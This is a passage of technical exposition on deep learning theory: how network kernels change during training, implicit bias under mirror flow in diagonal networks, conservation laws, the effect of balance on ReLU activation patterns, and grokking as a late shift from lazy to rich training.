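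p = (a + 2c − 1)/a

measures how easy the task is. If p is below 1, much of the target lies in directions in which the inputs vary little, and the length of β* diverges as the number of input coordinates d goes to infinity. If p is above 1, the length stays bounded.

The proof covers gradient flow on the expected loss, starting from small random weights. The main idea is to replace training time t with a rescaled time τ whose rate is set by the preconditioner, dτ/dt = ‖β‖^(2−2/N).

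1. In terms of τ, the network has learned the coefficients with λᵢτ well above 1 and hardly begun on the rest. Summing the loss from the unlearned ones gives L ~ τ^(−p) at every depth.
2. The squared length of β is roughly the sum of the learned β*ᵢ², which grows as τ^(1−p) when p < 1 and levels off when p > 1.
3. For p < 1, the clock therefore speeds up as dτ/dt ~ τ^((1−p)(N−1)/N), and integrating gives t ~ τ^((1+p(N−1))/N).
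4. Substituting into step 1 gives

L ~ t^(−pN/(1+p(N−1))) for p < 1, and L ~ t^(−p) for p > 1.

At p = 1, depth changes only a logarithmic factor. The next table gives the exponents for p = 0.4 and how much longer training must run to cut the loss by another factor of 10.

| Layers | Decay exponent | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 316-fold |
| 2 | 0.57 | 56-fold |
| 4 | 0.73 | 24-fold |

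A kernel frozen at any moment would predict an exponent of 0.40 for all three networks. For the deeper ones, this prediction overestimates the loss by a factor that grows with time. On easy tasks, β stops growing, so M eventually settles. A frozen kernel then gives the right exponent, although the initial kernel may still be far too small.

The exponents describe training only after β has moved away from zero. For N ≥ 3 this takes a time of order s^(−(N−2)), where s is the initial weight scale, so a deep network can lag behind a shallower one for a long time despite its steeper curve. For p < 1, Watanabe and colleagues proved the same exponents for standard weights with s = 1, which avoids the long delay. With s = 1, however, the power law can be hard to see, because the layers must grow well beyond their initial scale but can grow only to about d^((1−2c)/(2N)) before the power law ends.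 In their experiment with p = 0.4 and d = 8,192, this limit is about 21 for two layers and 4.6 for four. The measured exponents approached the predicted ones as d increased, but more slowly in deeper networks.

### Conflicting predictions about depth

Bordelon and Pehlevan had predicted that hard tasks follow L ~ t^(−2p/(1+p)) in linear networks with any number of hidden layers. This is faster than the t^(−p) of lazy training, so feature learning helps in their theory too, but adding layers beyond the second does not change the exponent. For p = 0.4 the exponent is 0.57, which matches Watanabe and colleagues' result for two layers.

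Watanabe and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a step in the earlier derivation that took the relation between layer growth and kernel growth from a two-layer model and applied it to deeper ones. If each layer has scale u, the kernel grows as u² with two layers but as u^(2N−2) with N. The new proof does not strictly refute the old prediction, because Bordelon and Pehlevan study a different setting, in which networks have mean-field scaling, and their theory also covers random batches. But the formula for M supports the depth-dependent growth, and it is hard to see why the change of setting would remove it.

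Watanabe and colleagues also tested the effect outside their theoretical model. They used all five million images of CIFAR-5M, an enlarged version of CIFAR-10, to build a regression task that separates airplanes from everything else. The task's spectrum approximately followed a power law with p = 0.478. Linear networks with one to four layers learned faster as depth increased, and their loss curves nearly coincided when plotted against τ. This is good evidence that real images can produce a task that is hard in the theory's sense, but the networks were still linear and each curve came from a single run.

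The results were weaker for ReLU networks of two to four layers. On an artificial task with p = 0.6, deeper networks reached a lower loss late in training, while with p = 1.4 the loss curves crossed and depth gave no consistent advantage. The target was a linear function in both cases, so the test shows little about tasks that need a nonlinear network.

All of these comparisons used the same learning rate at every depth, but a growing M also makes training less stable. Once a network has learned its leading coefficient, gradient descent with step size η remains stable only if η‖β‖^(2−2/N)λ₁ is below about 2. Each stable step therefore advances τ by at most about 2/λ₁ at any depth, and a one-layer model with a well-chosen learning rate can advance it almost as fast. Since the loss depends on τ in the same way at every depth, the best loss after k stable steps scales as k^(−p) regardless of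 depth. The steeper exponents hold in gradient-flow time, or when all networks share a small learning rate, but they do not imply that a deep linear network needs fewer steps than a well-tuned shallow one. This is consistent with the slight slowdown that Arora and colleagues measured for squared error.

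## Diagonal networks and mirror flow: when the preconditioner depends only on the function

For the one-neuron network and for balanced deep linear networks, the induced preconditioner M depends only on the predictor β and on quantities fixed at the start. The weights then drop out of dβ/dt = −M Xᵀr, which becomes a closed equation for β. If many predictors fit the data exactly, we may be able to use this equation to find which of them training favors. Researchers call this preference *implicit bias* because the loss contains no term that favors one fit over another.

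### The diagonal network

Woodworth and colleagues studied a model in which each coefficient has two weights of its own,

βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²,

and every weight starts at the same value α. (In earlier sections α was an output factor.) It is equivalent to a linear network with diagonal weight matrices. The subtraction lets a coefficient take either sign, and it lets β start at zero without getting stuck there.

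Write g = Xᵀr for the gradient of the loss with respect to β. Each coefficient's weights follow

du/dt = −2ug and dv/dt = 2vg.

One weight grows by exactly the factor by which the other shrinks, so the product uv keeps its initial value α². The formula M = G P Gᵀ gives a diagonal matrix with entries 4(u² + v²). Since (u² + v²)² = (u² − v²)² + 4u²v², each entry is

M = 4√(β² + 4α⁴).

| α | M at β = 0 | M at β = 1 | Growth |
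|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8.94 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 4.00 | 50-fold |
| 0.01 | 0.0008 | 4.00 | 5,000-fold |

With α = 1, the kernel barely changes while a coefficient grows to 1. With small α, M is close to 4|β| once |β| is well above α², so coefficients that have already grown change much faster than the rest.

### From the preconditioner to the endpoint

Dividing the equation of motion by M gives (1/M) dβ/dt = −g. The left side is the time derivative of the integral of 1/M, so integrating over training gives

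¼ arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²) = (Xᵀν)ᵢ, where ν = −∫ r dt.

The vector ν has one entry per training example. Integrating 1/M a second time gives a convex function,

q(β) = ¼ [β arcsinh(β/2α²) − √(β² + 4α⁴) + 2α²].

Let Q be the sum of q over all coefficients. The equation above then reads ∇Q(β) = Xᵀν.

Suppose training ends at a β that fits the data. Any other fit differs from it by a vector z with Xz = 0. To first order, moving along z changes Q by zᵀXᵀν = (Xz)ᵀν = 0. Because Q is convex, no other fit has a smaller Q. This is the main theorem of Woodworth and colleagues, whose Q is four times the one here.

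The two extremes of α give familiar solutions.

- When α is large, βᵢ/α² is small and q is approximately β²/(16α²). Training picks the fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm, the ordinary length of β.
- When α is small, q is approximately ¼|β| (log(|β|/α²) − 1). The term log(1/α²) eventually dominates, so Q is nearly proportional to the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values. Minimizing the ℓ1 norm tends to set many coefficients to zero.

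For a single training input (2, 1) with label 2, the β that fits the label exactly with the smallest ℓ2 norm is (0.8, 0.4), and the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm is (1, 0). Solving the equation for β gives the endpoints below.

| α | Endpoint of training | Fixed-kernel prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.80, 0.39) | (0.8, 0.4) |
| 0.1 | (0.95, 0.10) | (0.8, 0.4) |
| 0.01 | (0.995, 0.010) | (0.8, 0.4) |

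The initial kernel is 8α²xᵀx′. Its shape does not depend on α, so the fixed-kernel solution always predicts the ℓ2 answer.

The ℓ1 limit is much harder to reach than the ℓ2 limit. Woodworth and colleagues give sufficient conditions for both. If the minimum-ℓ2 solution has length 1, then α = 6.8 guarantees a squared length within 10% of the minimum. If the minimum-ℓ1 solution has norm 1 and there are ten coefficients, they guarantee an ℓ1 norm within 10% of the minimum only for α below e⁻¹⁰⁰. That bound may well be pessimistic, but even with two coefficients, α may have to be tiny. If we change the training input to (1.1, 1) and the label to 1.1, the ℓ1 solution is still (1, 0), but training with α = 0.01 now ends at about (0.71, 0.32). Bringing the second coefficient down to 0.01 takes α = 10⁻¹¹. Woodworth and colleagues suggest that this is why the rich limit has been hard to show clearly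 in experiments on related models. They also found that deeper diagonal networks approach the ℓ1 solution faster as α shrinks.

The choice matters most when the true predictor is sparse. If only k of d coefficients are nonzero, the minimum-ℓ1 fit needs on the order of k log d examples to predict well, while the minimum-ℓ2 fit needs on the order of d. No kernel chosen in advance has the ℓ1 norm as its measure of complexity, so none can match this behavior on every dataset. Regression with the final kernel does give the minimum-ℓ1 fit in the limit of small α, but finding that kernel requires training the network. This regression minimizes Σ βᵢ²/Mᵢ among the predictors that fit the data, with Mᵢ proportional to the learned |βᵢ|, and the minimum-ℓ1 fit also satisfies the conditions for that minimum.

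### How the starting weights split the product

The squares in this model force each path's input and output weights to be equal. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* removes this restriction by using β = u₊v₊ − u₋v₋, with the same starting pair (u, v) on both paths. The preconditioner is then

M = √(k + 4β²), with √k = 2(u² + v²) at the start.

The regime here depends on the sum of squares, not the product uv. If u = v = 0.1, the product is 0.01 and M grows 50-fold as β goes from 0 to 1. If u = 0.00316 and v = 3.16, the product is the same, but M starts at 20 and grows by only 0.5%. Azulay and colleagues confirmed the effect in a simulated regression with 100 examples and 1,000 coefficients, five of them nonzero. Test error stayed high even at small initial scales when u and v started at very different sizes.

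### Mirror flow and the search for a potential

The diagonal network is an example of *mirror flow*, a preconditioned flow whose matrix is the inverse second derivative of a fixed convex function Q, the potential:

dβ/dt = −[∇²Q(β)]⁻¹ ∇L(β), or equivalently d∇Q(β)/dt = −∇L(β).

In the second form, the transformed variable ∇Q(β) follows the plain gradient. If a mirror flow for linear regression starts at β₀ and converges to an exact fit, it ends at the fit that minimizes the *Bregman divergence*

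Q(β) − Q(β₀) − ∇Q(β₀)ᵀ(β − β₀),

which measures how far Q at β lies above its tangent plane at β₀. For Q = ½‖β‖² this is half the squared distance from β₀, and the flow is ordinary gradient flow. The one-weight model β = θ² from the first section has M = 4β, so its potential is ¼(β log β − β), a form of negative entropy.

Two things must hold for a network to follow a mirror flow. M has to be a function of β (and of the starting weights), and M⁻¹ has to be the second derivative of something. The latter is a strong requirement. Mixed third derivatives do not depend on the order of differentiation, so if H = M⁻¹ is a second derivative, then

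∂Hᵢⱼ/∂βₖ = ∂Hᵢₖ/∂βⱼ for all i, j and k.

Gunasekar, Woodworth and Srebro (2020), in *Mirrorless Mirror Descent*, point out that even H = I + ββᵀ fails this test, because the derivative of H₁₂ = β₁β₂ with respect to β₁ is β₂, while the derivative of H₁₁ = 1 + β₁² with respect to β₂ is 0. A diagonal M always passes if each entry depends only on its own coefficient.

### The commuting condition

Checking for a potential this way requires a formula for M in terms of β, which may be hard to find. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, gave a test that uses only the map from weights to β. Treat each coefficient βᵢ as a function of the weights, and consider moving the weights along its gradient ∇βᵢ. The parametrization is *commuting* if moving along ∇βᵢ for one length of time and ∇βⱼ for another leads to the same weights in either order.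 In terms of derivatives, the Lie bracket

[∇βᵢ, ∇βⱼ] = (∇²βⱼ)∇βᵢ − (∇²βᵢ)∇βⱼ

must be zero for every pair. Diagonal networks pass because different coefficients use different weights.

Li and colleagues proved that gradient flow with a commuting parametrization is a mirror flow, provided that the derivative of β with respect to the weights has full rank and a technical condition holds. The potential Q depends on the parametrization and the starting weights but not on the loss. The proof uses the fact that, with a commuting parametrization, the order of movements does not matter, so the current weights depend only on the total movement along each gradient, μ = −∫∇L dt. β is therefore a function of μ, and inverting that function gives ∇Q. In the diagonal network, the function is βᵢ = 2α² sinh(4μᵢ).

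A single linear neuron with two inputs fails the test. Its weights are (a, w₁, w₂) and its coefficients are β₁ = aw₁ and β₂ = aw₂, so

∇β₁ = (w₁, a, 0), ∇β₂ = (w₂, 0, a) and [∇β₁, ∇β₂] = (0, −w₂, w₁).

The bracket is a rotation of w, so increasing β₁ and then β₂ leaves the input weights pointing in a slightly different direction than increasing β₂ and then β₁. Li and colleagues showed that matrix factorization, where the learned matrix is UUᵀ, also fails to commute, and that for some starting points and time-varying losses no potential can describe its flow. Commuting is not quite necessary, but they proved that a weaker condition is necessary and conjectured that it is also sufficient. Conversely, they proved that every mirror flow comes from gradient flow on some commuting parametrization.

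### Conservation laws

Without a potential, M may still be a function of β and the starting weights, as it is for the single neuron. Whether it is depends on how many independent quantities the flow conserves. A *conservation law* is a function h of the weights that stays constant under gradient flow for every dataset and loss. Since the weights move along a combination of the gradients ∇βᵢ, h is a conservation law exactly when ∇h is perpendicular to all of them. For the diagonal network, ∇β = (2u, −2v) and ∇(uv) = (v, u) have inner product zero, so uv is conserved.

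Each independent conservation law removes one dimension from the set of weights that training can reach. A diagonal network with d coefficients has 2d weights and d laws, which leaves d dimensions, as many as β has. A single linear neuron has d + 1 weights and one law, which also leaves d. In both cases, β and the conserved values determine the weights up to signs, which the starting point fixes, so they also determine M.

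Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, showed how to count the laws. Their method starts with the gradients ∇βᵢ, adds their Lie brackets, then the brackets of those, and continues until no new directions appear. The number of independent laws is the number of weights minus the number of directions, provided the number of directions is constant near the starting point. The method includes brackets because training can move the weights along them by alternating between gradients. They used this method to prove that the known balance laws are complete for two-layer linear networks and for two-layer ReLU networks without biases. They also checked some deeper networks by computer and found no further laws.

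The count also shows when a lower-dimensional flow exists. Marcotte and colleagues proved that β obeys a closed equation, at least for some time after the start, if the brackets add no new directions and the number of directions is constant. This condition is weaker than commuting, which requires the brackets to vanish. The single neuron's bracket, (0, −w₂, w₁), is not zero, but it equals (−w₂∇β₁ + w₁∇β₂)/a, a combination of the existing gradients. So M is a function of β even though there is no potential.

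Wider linear networks generally lack this property. A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs has eight weights and, generically, three conservation laws. These laws leave five dimensions, but the end-to-end matrix B has only four entries, so M can depend on one degree of freedom that B does not determine.

Special starting weights can remove that dependence. In *Intrinsic Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025) studied two-layer linear networks whose weight matrices have full rank and whose hidden layer is no wider than the larger of the input and output layers. They proved that B follows a closed equation for every loss in a broad class only if all hidden neurons have the same balance and none are coupled, which is the condition W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = δI from the previous section. The formulas for M in that section therefore depend on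 special starting weights, which a generic random start does not provide. The question is still open for wider hidden layers, except in networks with one input and one output, which always have a closed equation. For deeper networks with square weight matrices, Marcotte and colleagues showed that a similar condition at every layer is enough for a closed equation, although finding M then requires solving a polynomial matrix equation.

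For ReLU networks of any depth, one can get a closed equation by tracking more than the function, namely the list of products of weights along every path through the network. For almost every choice of starting weights, this list obeys a closed equation in some neighborhood of those weights. But the list can be very long, and the equation is not guaranteed to come from a potential, so the result does not determine which fit training selects.

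### Warping time

A single linear neuron has a potential only if time is rescaled at a variable rate. The rescaling does not change the path, so the endpoint is the same. Azulay and colleagues used this *time-warped mirror flow* for δ ≥ 0.

The input weights show why it works. With both learning rates equal to 1, they follow dw/dt = −a g. If a new clock τ runs at the rate |a|, then dw/dτ = −g up to a sign, which is how the transformed variable of a mirror flow should move. It remains to find a potential whose gradient is w. By the formulas for the single neuron, w has length √((κ − δ)/2), where κ = √(δ² + 4‖β‖²), and points along β or directly against it. Integrating the length (times √2, which has no effect on the endpoint) gives

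Ψ(β) = ⅓ (κ − 2δ) √(κ + δ).

Kunin and colleagues proved that for any δ, as long as β never passes through zero, training that fits the data ends at the fit that minimizes

Ψ(β) − √(κ₀ − δ) · β₀ᵀβ/‖β₀‖,

where κ₀ is the initial value of κ. As in the deep-network formula of the previous section, which for two layers is the case δ = 0, the terms favor a short β and the starting direction. For large positive δ, the expression is proportional to ‖β − β₀‖² apart from a constant, so training ends at the fit closest to where it started. For large negative δ it is nearly proportional to ‖β‖ minus the component of β along β₀, which is zero only if β keeps its original direction.

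Suppose the only training input is (1,0), with label 1. Fitting it requires β₁ = 1 but does not constrain β₂. Training starts from β₀ = (0.06, 0.08).

| δ | β₂ at the end | Fixed-kernel prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| −10 | 1.29 | 1.33 |

All three networks start with the same function and reach zero training loss, but their predictions on the input (0,1) differ by a factor of 16. The fixed-kernel prediction is worst for the balanced network, whose kernel changes most here. The downstream network fits this example mainly by stretching β, so its kernel changes little.

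As explained in the previous section, balanced and upstream linear networks with one output end at the minimum-ℓ2 fit as their starting weights shrink to zero, even if their kernel changes drastically. A diagonal network ends at the minimum-ℓ1 fit in the same limit.

With several neurons, each one needs its own rescaling of time, and in general no single rescaling works for all of them. Strictly balanced initializations are an exception, with potential ⅔‖β‖^(3/2) and rescaled time that advances at the rate √‖β‖.

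These results assume that training converges to a fit. For strictly balanced two-layer networks and any convex loss that has a minimum, *Optimization by Reparametrization* (Vega, Molinari and colleagues, 2026) proves that β converges and that the excess loss falls at least as fast as a constant divided by t. The main condition is that the initial loss is below the loss at β = 0. Since the loss never rises, β then stays at least a fixed distance from zero, where the potential has no second derivative and the clock would stop.

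### Weight decay

Everything so far relies on exact conservation, which weight decay breaks in a predictable way. If it shrinks every weight at the rate λ, the single neuron (with equal learning rates) follows

da/dt = −wᵀg − λa and dw/dt = −a g − λw.

The same calculation that showed δ to be constant now gives dδ/dt = −2λδ, so

δ(t) = δ(0) e^(−2λt) and dβ/dt = −M g − 2λβ.

The last term is a drift toward zero that does not depend on the data. The equation is still closed, because δ(t) is a known function of time, but M now changes even when β does not. Starting from δ = 10 with λ = 0.01, δ takes about 230 time units to fall to 0.1. The upstream network in the earlier examples fits its data in less than one time unit, so a fixed kernel describes the fitting well. The fixed-kernel description fails later, after the imbalance that kept the kernel constant has decayed.

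In the diagonal network, uv shrinks as α²e^(−2λt), as if training had started from ever smaller weights. For α = 1 and λ = 0.01, uv is about 10⁻⁴ at t = 460, the same as at initialization with α = 0.01. As uv vanishes, the penalty on the weights, (λ/2)Σ(uᵢ² + vᵢ²), approaches (λ/2)‖β‖₁. Training then minimizes the loss plus an ℓ1 penalty regardless of the initial scale, even if the network began in the ℓ2 regime.

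Li and Huang found a similar loss of memory in a more abstract model of a wide network. They let the output layer adjust instantly to the features below it and followed the kernel K formed by the inner products of those features. Weight decay of strength μ on the features adds a term −2μK to dK/dt, and only directions useful for the task can offset it. For one example with label y, and decay ρ on the output layer, the equation is

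dk/dt = 2ρy²k/(ρ + k)² − 2μk.

A small k grows only if y² exceeds μρ. With μ = ρ = 0.1, a label of 1 leads to k = 0.9 from any positive starting value, while with a label of 0.05 the feature shrinks to zero. They also proved, without assuming that the output layer adjusts instantly, that any stable final kernel has rank at most the number of outputs. Their model treats features as free variables, so it leaves out any limits that a real architecture places on them.

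### Finite steps and noise

Finite steps also break conservation, as Marcotte and colleagues note in their 2023 paper. In the diagonal network, one gradient descent step of size η multiplies u by 1 − 2ηg and v by 1 + 2ηg, so

(uv)_new = (1 − 4η²g²) uv.

The product shrinks as long as η|g| is below about 0.7. Each coefficient ends up with its own effective α, smaller than the initial one, which pushes the solution toward the ℓ1 side. The total effect over a run fades in proportion to η as the steps get smaller. This agrees with the results of Hofmann (2026) and of Beneventano and Woodworth (2025) for linear neurons, where finite steps also reduced the imbalance.

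Gradient descent on the weights also differs from the usual discrete versions of mirror flow, two of which Gunasekar and colleagues describe. Natural gradient descent holds both M and the gradient fixed during a step, while mirror descent holds only the gradient fixed and lets M change. For a diagonal network with β well above α² and ηg = −0.1, one step multiplies β by 1.40 under natural gradient descent, 1.44 under gradient descent on the weights and 1.49 under mirror descent. All three follow the same flow when the steps are small enough.

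Noise strengthens the shrinkage, because g² stays positive even when the average gradient is zero. If the gradient of a coefficient fluctuates with a typical size of 1 and η = 0.01, the product uv shrinks by a factor of 10,000 in about 23,000 steps, which is equivalent to starting with α 100 times smaller. Vega and colleagues cite earlier work in which stochastic gradients biased diagonal networks more strongly toward sparse solutions than full gradients did. Noise from random batches vanishes as the network approaches an exact fit, so this drift eventually stops, unlike the drift from label noise that Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied.

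Li and Huang proved that, at any moment, the noise's effect on their kernel lies in a subspace whose dimension is at most proportional to the number of outputs, however wide the network is.

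## ReLU networks: a kernel that moves when neurons switch on and off

Every neuron in a linear network responds to every input, so the kernel K = X M Xᵀ can change only if M changes. A ReLU neuron outputs max(0, wᵀx), which is zero for all inputs on one side of a boundary set by its weights w. If training moves this boundary past a training input, the kernel changes even if M does not.

### One preconditioner per neuron

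Consider the two-layer network f(x) = Σₖ aₖ max(0, wₖᵀx), without biases. Let cₖᵢ be 1 if neuron k is active on input xᵢ, meaning that wₖᵀxᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise. The neuron then adds cₖᵢ βₖᵀxᵢ to the output, where βₖ = aₖwₖ. Kunin and colleagues derived the motion of each βₖ separately. Under gradient flow,

daₖ/dt = −η_a wₖᵀξₖ and dwₖ/dt = −η_w aₖξₖ, with ξₖ = Σᵢ cₖᵢ rᵢ xᵢ.

The product rule gives

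dβₖ/dt = −Mₖ ξₖ, with Mₖ = η_w aₖ² I + η_a wₖwₖᵀ.

This is the equation for a single linear neuron, with ξₖ in place of Xᵀr. Each neuron still conserves the balance δₖ = η_w aₖ² − η_a‖wₖ‖², and the earlier formula for M in terms of β and δ holds for each Mₖ if βₖ is not zero. But ξₖ differs between neurons because each neuron receives errors only from the inputs on which it is active. A neuron that is inactive on the whole training set has ξₖ = 0 and stops learning.

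The derivative of f(xᵢ) is cₖᵢ wₖᵀxᵢ with respect to aₖ and cₖᵢ aₖxᵢ with respect to wₖ. Multiplying the derivatives for two inputs, weighting them by the learning rates and adding them up gives the kernel:

Kᵢⱼ = Σₖ cₖᵢ xᵢᵀ Mₖ xⱼ cₖⱼ.

A neuron contributes to Kᵢⱼ only if it is active on both xᵢ and xⱼ. The matrices Mₖ change smoothly, but the activation pattern (the table of all the cₖᵢ) changes in jumps. The output does not jump when a neuron switches on, because wₖᵀxᵢ is zero at that moment.

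We now have to follow every βₖ to predict the motion, because the function alone no longer determines the kernel. Kunin and colleagues note that a mirror-flow analysis of such networks is very difficult or, in some cases, provably impossible. The previous section's formulas for the endpoint of training therefore have no general counterpart here.

### A boundary that crosses an input

Take one neuron with a = 1 and w = (0.1, −0.2), both learning rates equal to 1, and two training inputs, x₁ = (1,0) and x₂ = (1,1), both with label 1. Since wᵀx₁ = 0.1 and wᵀx₂ = −0.1, the neuron is active only on x₁, and the kernel is

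K = [1.01 0; 0 0].

The second row is zero, so a fixed kernel predicts that the error on x₂ will never fall.

Training on x₁ increases the first coordinate of w. At about t = 0.12, w reaches (0.2, −0.2) and the neuron's boundary passes through x₂. The conserved balance, δ = 0.95, gives a² = 1.03 at that moment. Just before and just after the crossing, the kernel is

[1.07 0; 0 0] and [1.07 1.03; 1.03 2.06].

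The eigenvalues of M have grown by only 3% and 6% since the start, but the kernel distance from the start jumps from 0 to 0.61. The neuron can now learn from x₂, and both errors go to zero. By the end of training, growth in M has roughly doubled the kernel to [2.21 2.21; 2.21 3.80]. This later growth hardly changes the kernel's shape, since the distance between the kernel just after the crossing and the final one is less than 0.003.

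### Training only the biases

Chaudhari and Moura (2026), in *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, studied a setting in which the activation pattern is the only thing that can move the kernel. They froze all the weights of a two-layer ReLU network at random values and trained only the biases, the constants added to each neuron's input. A bias acts like an input weight on an extra coordinate that is the same for every input. Freezing everything else leaves Mₖ with a single nonzero entry, which stays constant because aₖ does. With h neurons and output weights of equal magnitude, the kernel becomes

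Kᵢⱼ = (C/h) × (number of neurons active on both xᵢ and xⱼ),

where C depends on the scales of the weights and biases. As long as no neuron switches on or off, training is exactly linear least squares with a fixed kernel. Each flip changes any entry of the kernel by at most C/h and starts a new least-squares problem.

In wider networks, more neurons flip, but their combined effect on the kernel is smaller. Each bias moves by about 1/√h, so a neuron can flip on an input only if its boundary starts within about that distance of the input. Roughly a fraction 1/√h of the h neurons start that close, which is about √h neurons. Chaudhari and Moura proved that, with high probability and over any fixed training time, the number of flips per input is at most a multiple of √h and the change in the kernel is at most a multiple of 1/√h. Their result covers a ReLU case that Jacot and colleagues' theorem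 leaves out.

They tested the result on 30 training inputs in five dimensions. The table's last column gives the difference between the test predictions of the trained network and those of the fixed-kernel solution, relative to how far the fixed-kernel predictions moved during training.

| Width | Flips per training input | Share of neurons | Change in kernel | Difference in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
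| 256 | 32 | 12.5% | 6.5% | 17% |
| 1,024 | 57 | 5.6% | 2.1% | 6.6% |
| 4,096 | 117 | 2.9% | 0.77% | 2.1% |
| 16,384 | 231 | 1.4% | 0.28% | 1.5% |

The kernel changed less than the bound allows, partly because flips in opposite directions can cancel. At every width, the fixed-kernel predictions were off by a larger percentage than the kernel changed, so a noticeable prediction error can accompany a small measured change in the kernel.

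### How balance controls the activation pattern

Biases can only shift a neuron's boundary. Input weights can also turn it, and the balance δₖ determines how fast. Let μₖ = aₖ‖wₖ‖ be the signed size of a neuron's contribution and ŵₖ the direction of its input weights. With both learning rates equal to 1, Kunin and colleagues' equations are

dμₖ/dt = −κₖ ŵₖᵀξₖ and dŵₖ/dt = −(κₖ + δₖ)/(2μₖ) · (I − ŵₖŵₖᵀ) ξₖ,

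where κₖ = √(δₖ² + 4μₖ²). The next table evaluates the two coefficients for a neuron that starts with μ = 0.01.

| Start | Growth coefficient | Turning coefficient | Mₖ during training | Activation pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream, δ = 1 | 1.0 | 100 | nearly constant | changes quickly |
| Balanced, δ = 0 | 0.02 | 1 | changes | changes |
| Downstream, δ = −1 | 1.0 | 0.01 | nearly constant | nearly fixed |

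A downstream neuron changes in magnitude but not direction, so the network fits the data by reweighting fixed features, and the kernel stays almost constant. If there are too few neurons to fit the data this way, a delayed rich phase follows, as in linear networks.

Balanced neurons with small weights turn first and grow later, as in silent alignment. While the outputs are close to zero, each neuron turns independently, toward directions that depend only on the data. The activation pattern changes rapidly during this phase, although the function hardly changes. The neurons then grow as the network fits the labels, and they may keep turning. Several groups have derived the directions of the first phase exactly, but only for specially structured data, such as orthogonal inputs.

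Upstream neurons change direction fastest. In a linear network, this hardly affects the kernel, so training is lazy. In a ReLU network, it changes which inputs activate each neuron, so training can be rich even though each Mₖ is nearly constant.

Upstream learning also needs very little weight movement. The upstream neuron in the table has a ≈ 1 and ‖w‖ ≈ 0.01, so turning w by 90 degrees moves it by 0.014. The downstream neuron has these sizes reversed, so the same turn would move w by 1.4. A small distance from the initial weights is therefore not evidence of lazy training in a ReLU network.

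The advantage depends on the neuron's starting contribution being small. With δ = 1 and μ = 4, the turning coefficient is 1.1 and the growth coefficient is 8.1, so the neuron can change the output substantially before it turns much. This agrees with Chizat and colleagues' finding that large initial weights make ReLU networks lazy.

In 2021, Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in infinitely wide ReLU networks. But balance does not explain the contrast between NTK and mean-field scaling. Kunin and colleagues point out that both scalings give the neurons the same random distribution of δₖ, centered on zero.

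### The teacher–student experiments

Kunin and colleagues tested these predictions by training a student ReLU network with 50 hidden neurons on 1,000 examples labeled by a teacher network with three. The inputs had 100 dimensions. The student's neurons started in pairs with opposite output weights, so its initial output was exactly zero. They varied the overall scale τ, where |μ| = τ² for each neuron, from 0.1 to 2, and the balance δ from −1 to 1, with 16 random seeds per setting. At τ = 0.1, the two ends of the δ range have the same μ and δ as the upstream and downstream rows of the table above.

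With small upstream initializations, the network learned features quickly and reached the lowest test loss. Its activation patterns changed a lot while its weights moved little. With small downstream initializations, the weights had to move far to fit the data, and the rich phase was delayed. In a two-dimensional version with 20 examples, only the upstream student's neurons aligned closely with the teacher's three directions.

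The setup favors feature learning because the labels depend on only three directions. The result is good evidence for the mechanism, but it does not show that upstream initializations help on ordinary tasks.

### Upstream starts in deeper networks

To test deeper networks, Kunin and colleagues divided the initial weights of the first layer by a factor α. In networks without normalization layers, they also multiplied the initial weights of the last layer by α, which leaves the initial function unchanged. Values of α above 1 make the initialization more upstream.

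- **Handwritten digits.** They trained the small convolutional network LeNet-5 for 500 epochs and averaged eight runs. The kernel's movement followed changes in the activation pattern more closely than the distance the weights traveled, and changing α could strengthen or weaken it.
- **First-layer filters.** Image networks often learn filters that detect edges. In a small residual network trained on CIFAR-10, with filters enlarged to 15 × 15 pixels, smaller initial filters led to much smoother learned ones, at similar accuracy. Some of this effect may simply be leftover noise, because the runs used no weight decay to remove the random initial values.
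- **Hierarchical data.** The Random Hierarchy Model generates artificial classification tasks by expanding a class label into a pair of symbols, each of those into another pair, and so on. The version here had three levels, eight classes and four equivalent pairs for each symbol, which gives 131,072 possible inputs from 96 rules. A network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons needed fewer training examples with an upstream start and more with a downstream one.

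In the networks without normalization layers, imbalance in either direction makes the initial kernel larger, which speeds up training at a given learning rate. Upstream and downstream starts had opposite effects on the hierarchical task, so the larger kernel alone cannot explain the result.

### Grokking as a late change of kernel

*Grokking* is a long delay between fitting the training data and generalizing to new data. Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 in networks that learned modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues proposed that the network first fits the training data with roughly its initial kernel, which generalizes badly, and adapts the kernel only later.

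Kumar and colleagues' main example is a two-layer network whose activation function has a linear and a small quadratic part. The target is the square of one hidden linear combination of d inputs. Regression with the initial kernel needs on the order of d² examples to learn it, while a network that learns the hidden direction needs on the order of d. With a training set between these two sizes, the network can generalize only if its kernel changes. Kumar and colleagues delayed that change by multiplying the output by a large factor, and the network grokked. A small factor removed the delay. They used plain gradient descent without weight decay, and the weights grew during training, which contradicts earlier explanations based on shrinking weights.

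They also produced grokking by changing only the labels. When the labels were the leading eigenvector of the initial kernel, the network generalized at once. It grokked when they were the 70th eigenvector and never generalized when they were the 100th. Grokking therefore requires an initial kernel that suits the task badly, but not so badly that the available data cannot correct it. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, adds that a network may not grok because it stayed lazy, learned features early, or learned features that do not generalize.

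The account has to explain why the kernel keeps moving after the network has fitted its training data, since the kernel's rate of change is proportional to the errors. Weight decay is one answer. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyzes a fast phase that reaches the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift toward the rich one, which weight decay can trigger or accelerate. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, derived what drives this drift. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, as in the single linear neuron, weight decay of strength λ shrinks the output at the rate 2λ. The errors then follow

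dr/dt = −(K + 2λI) r − 2λy.

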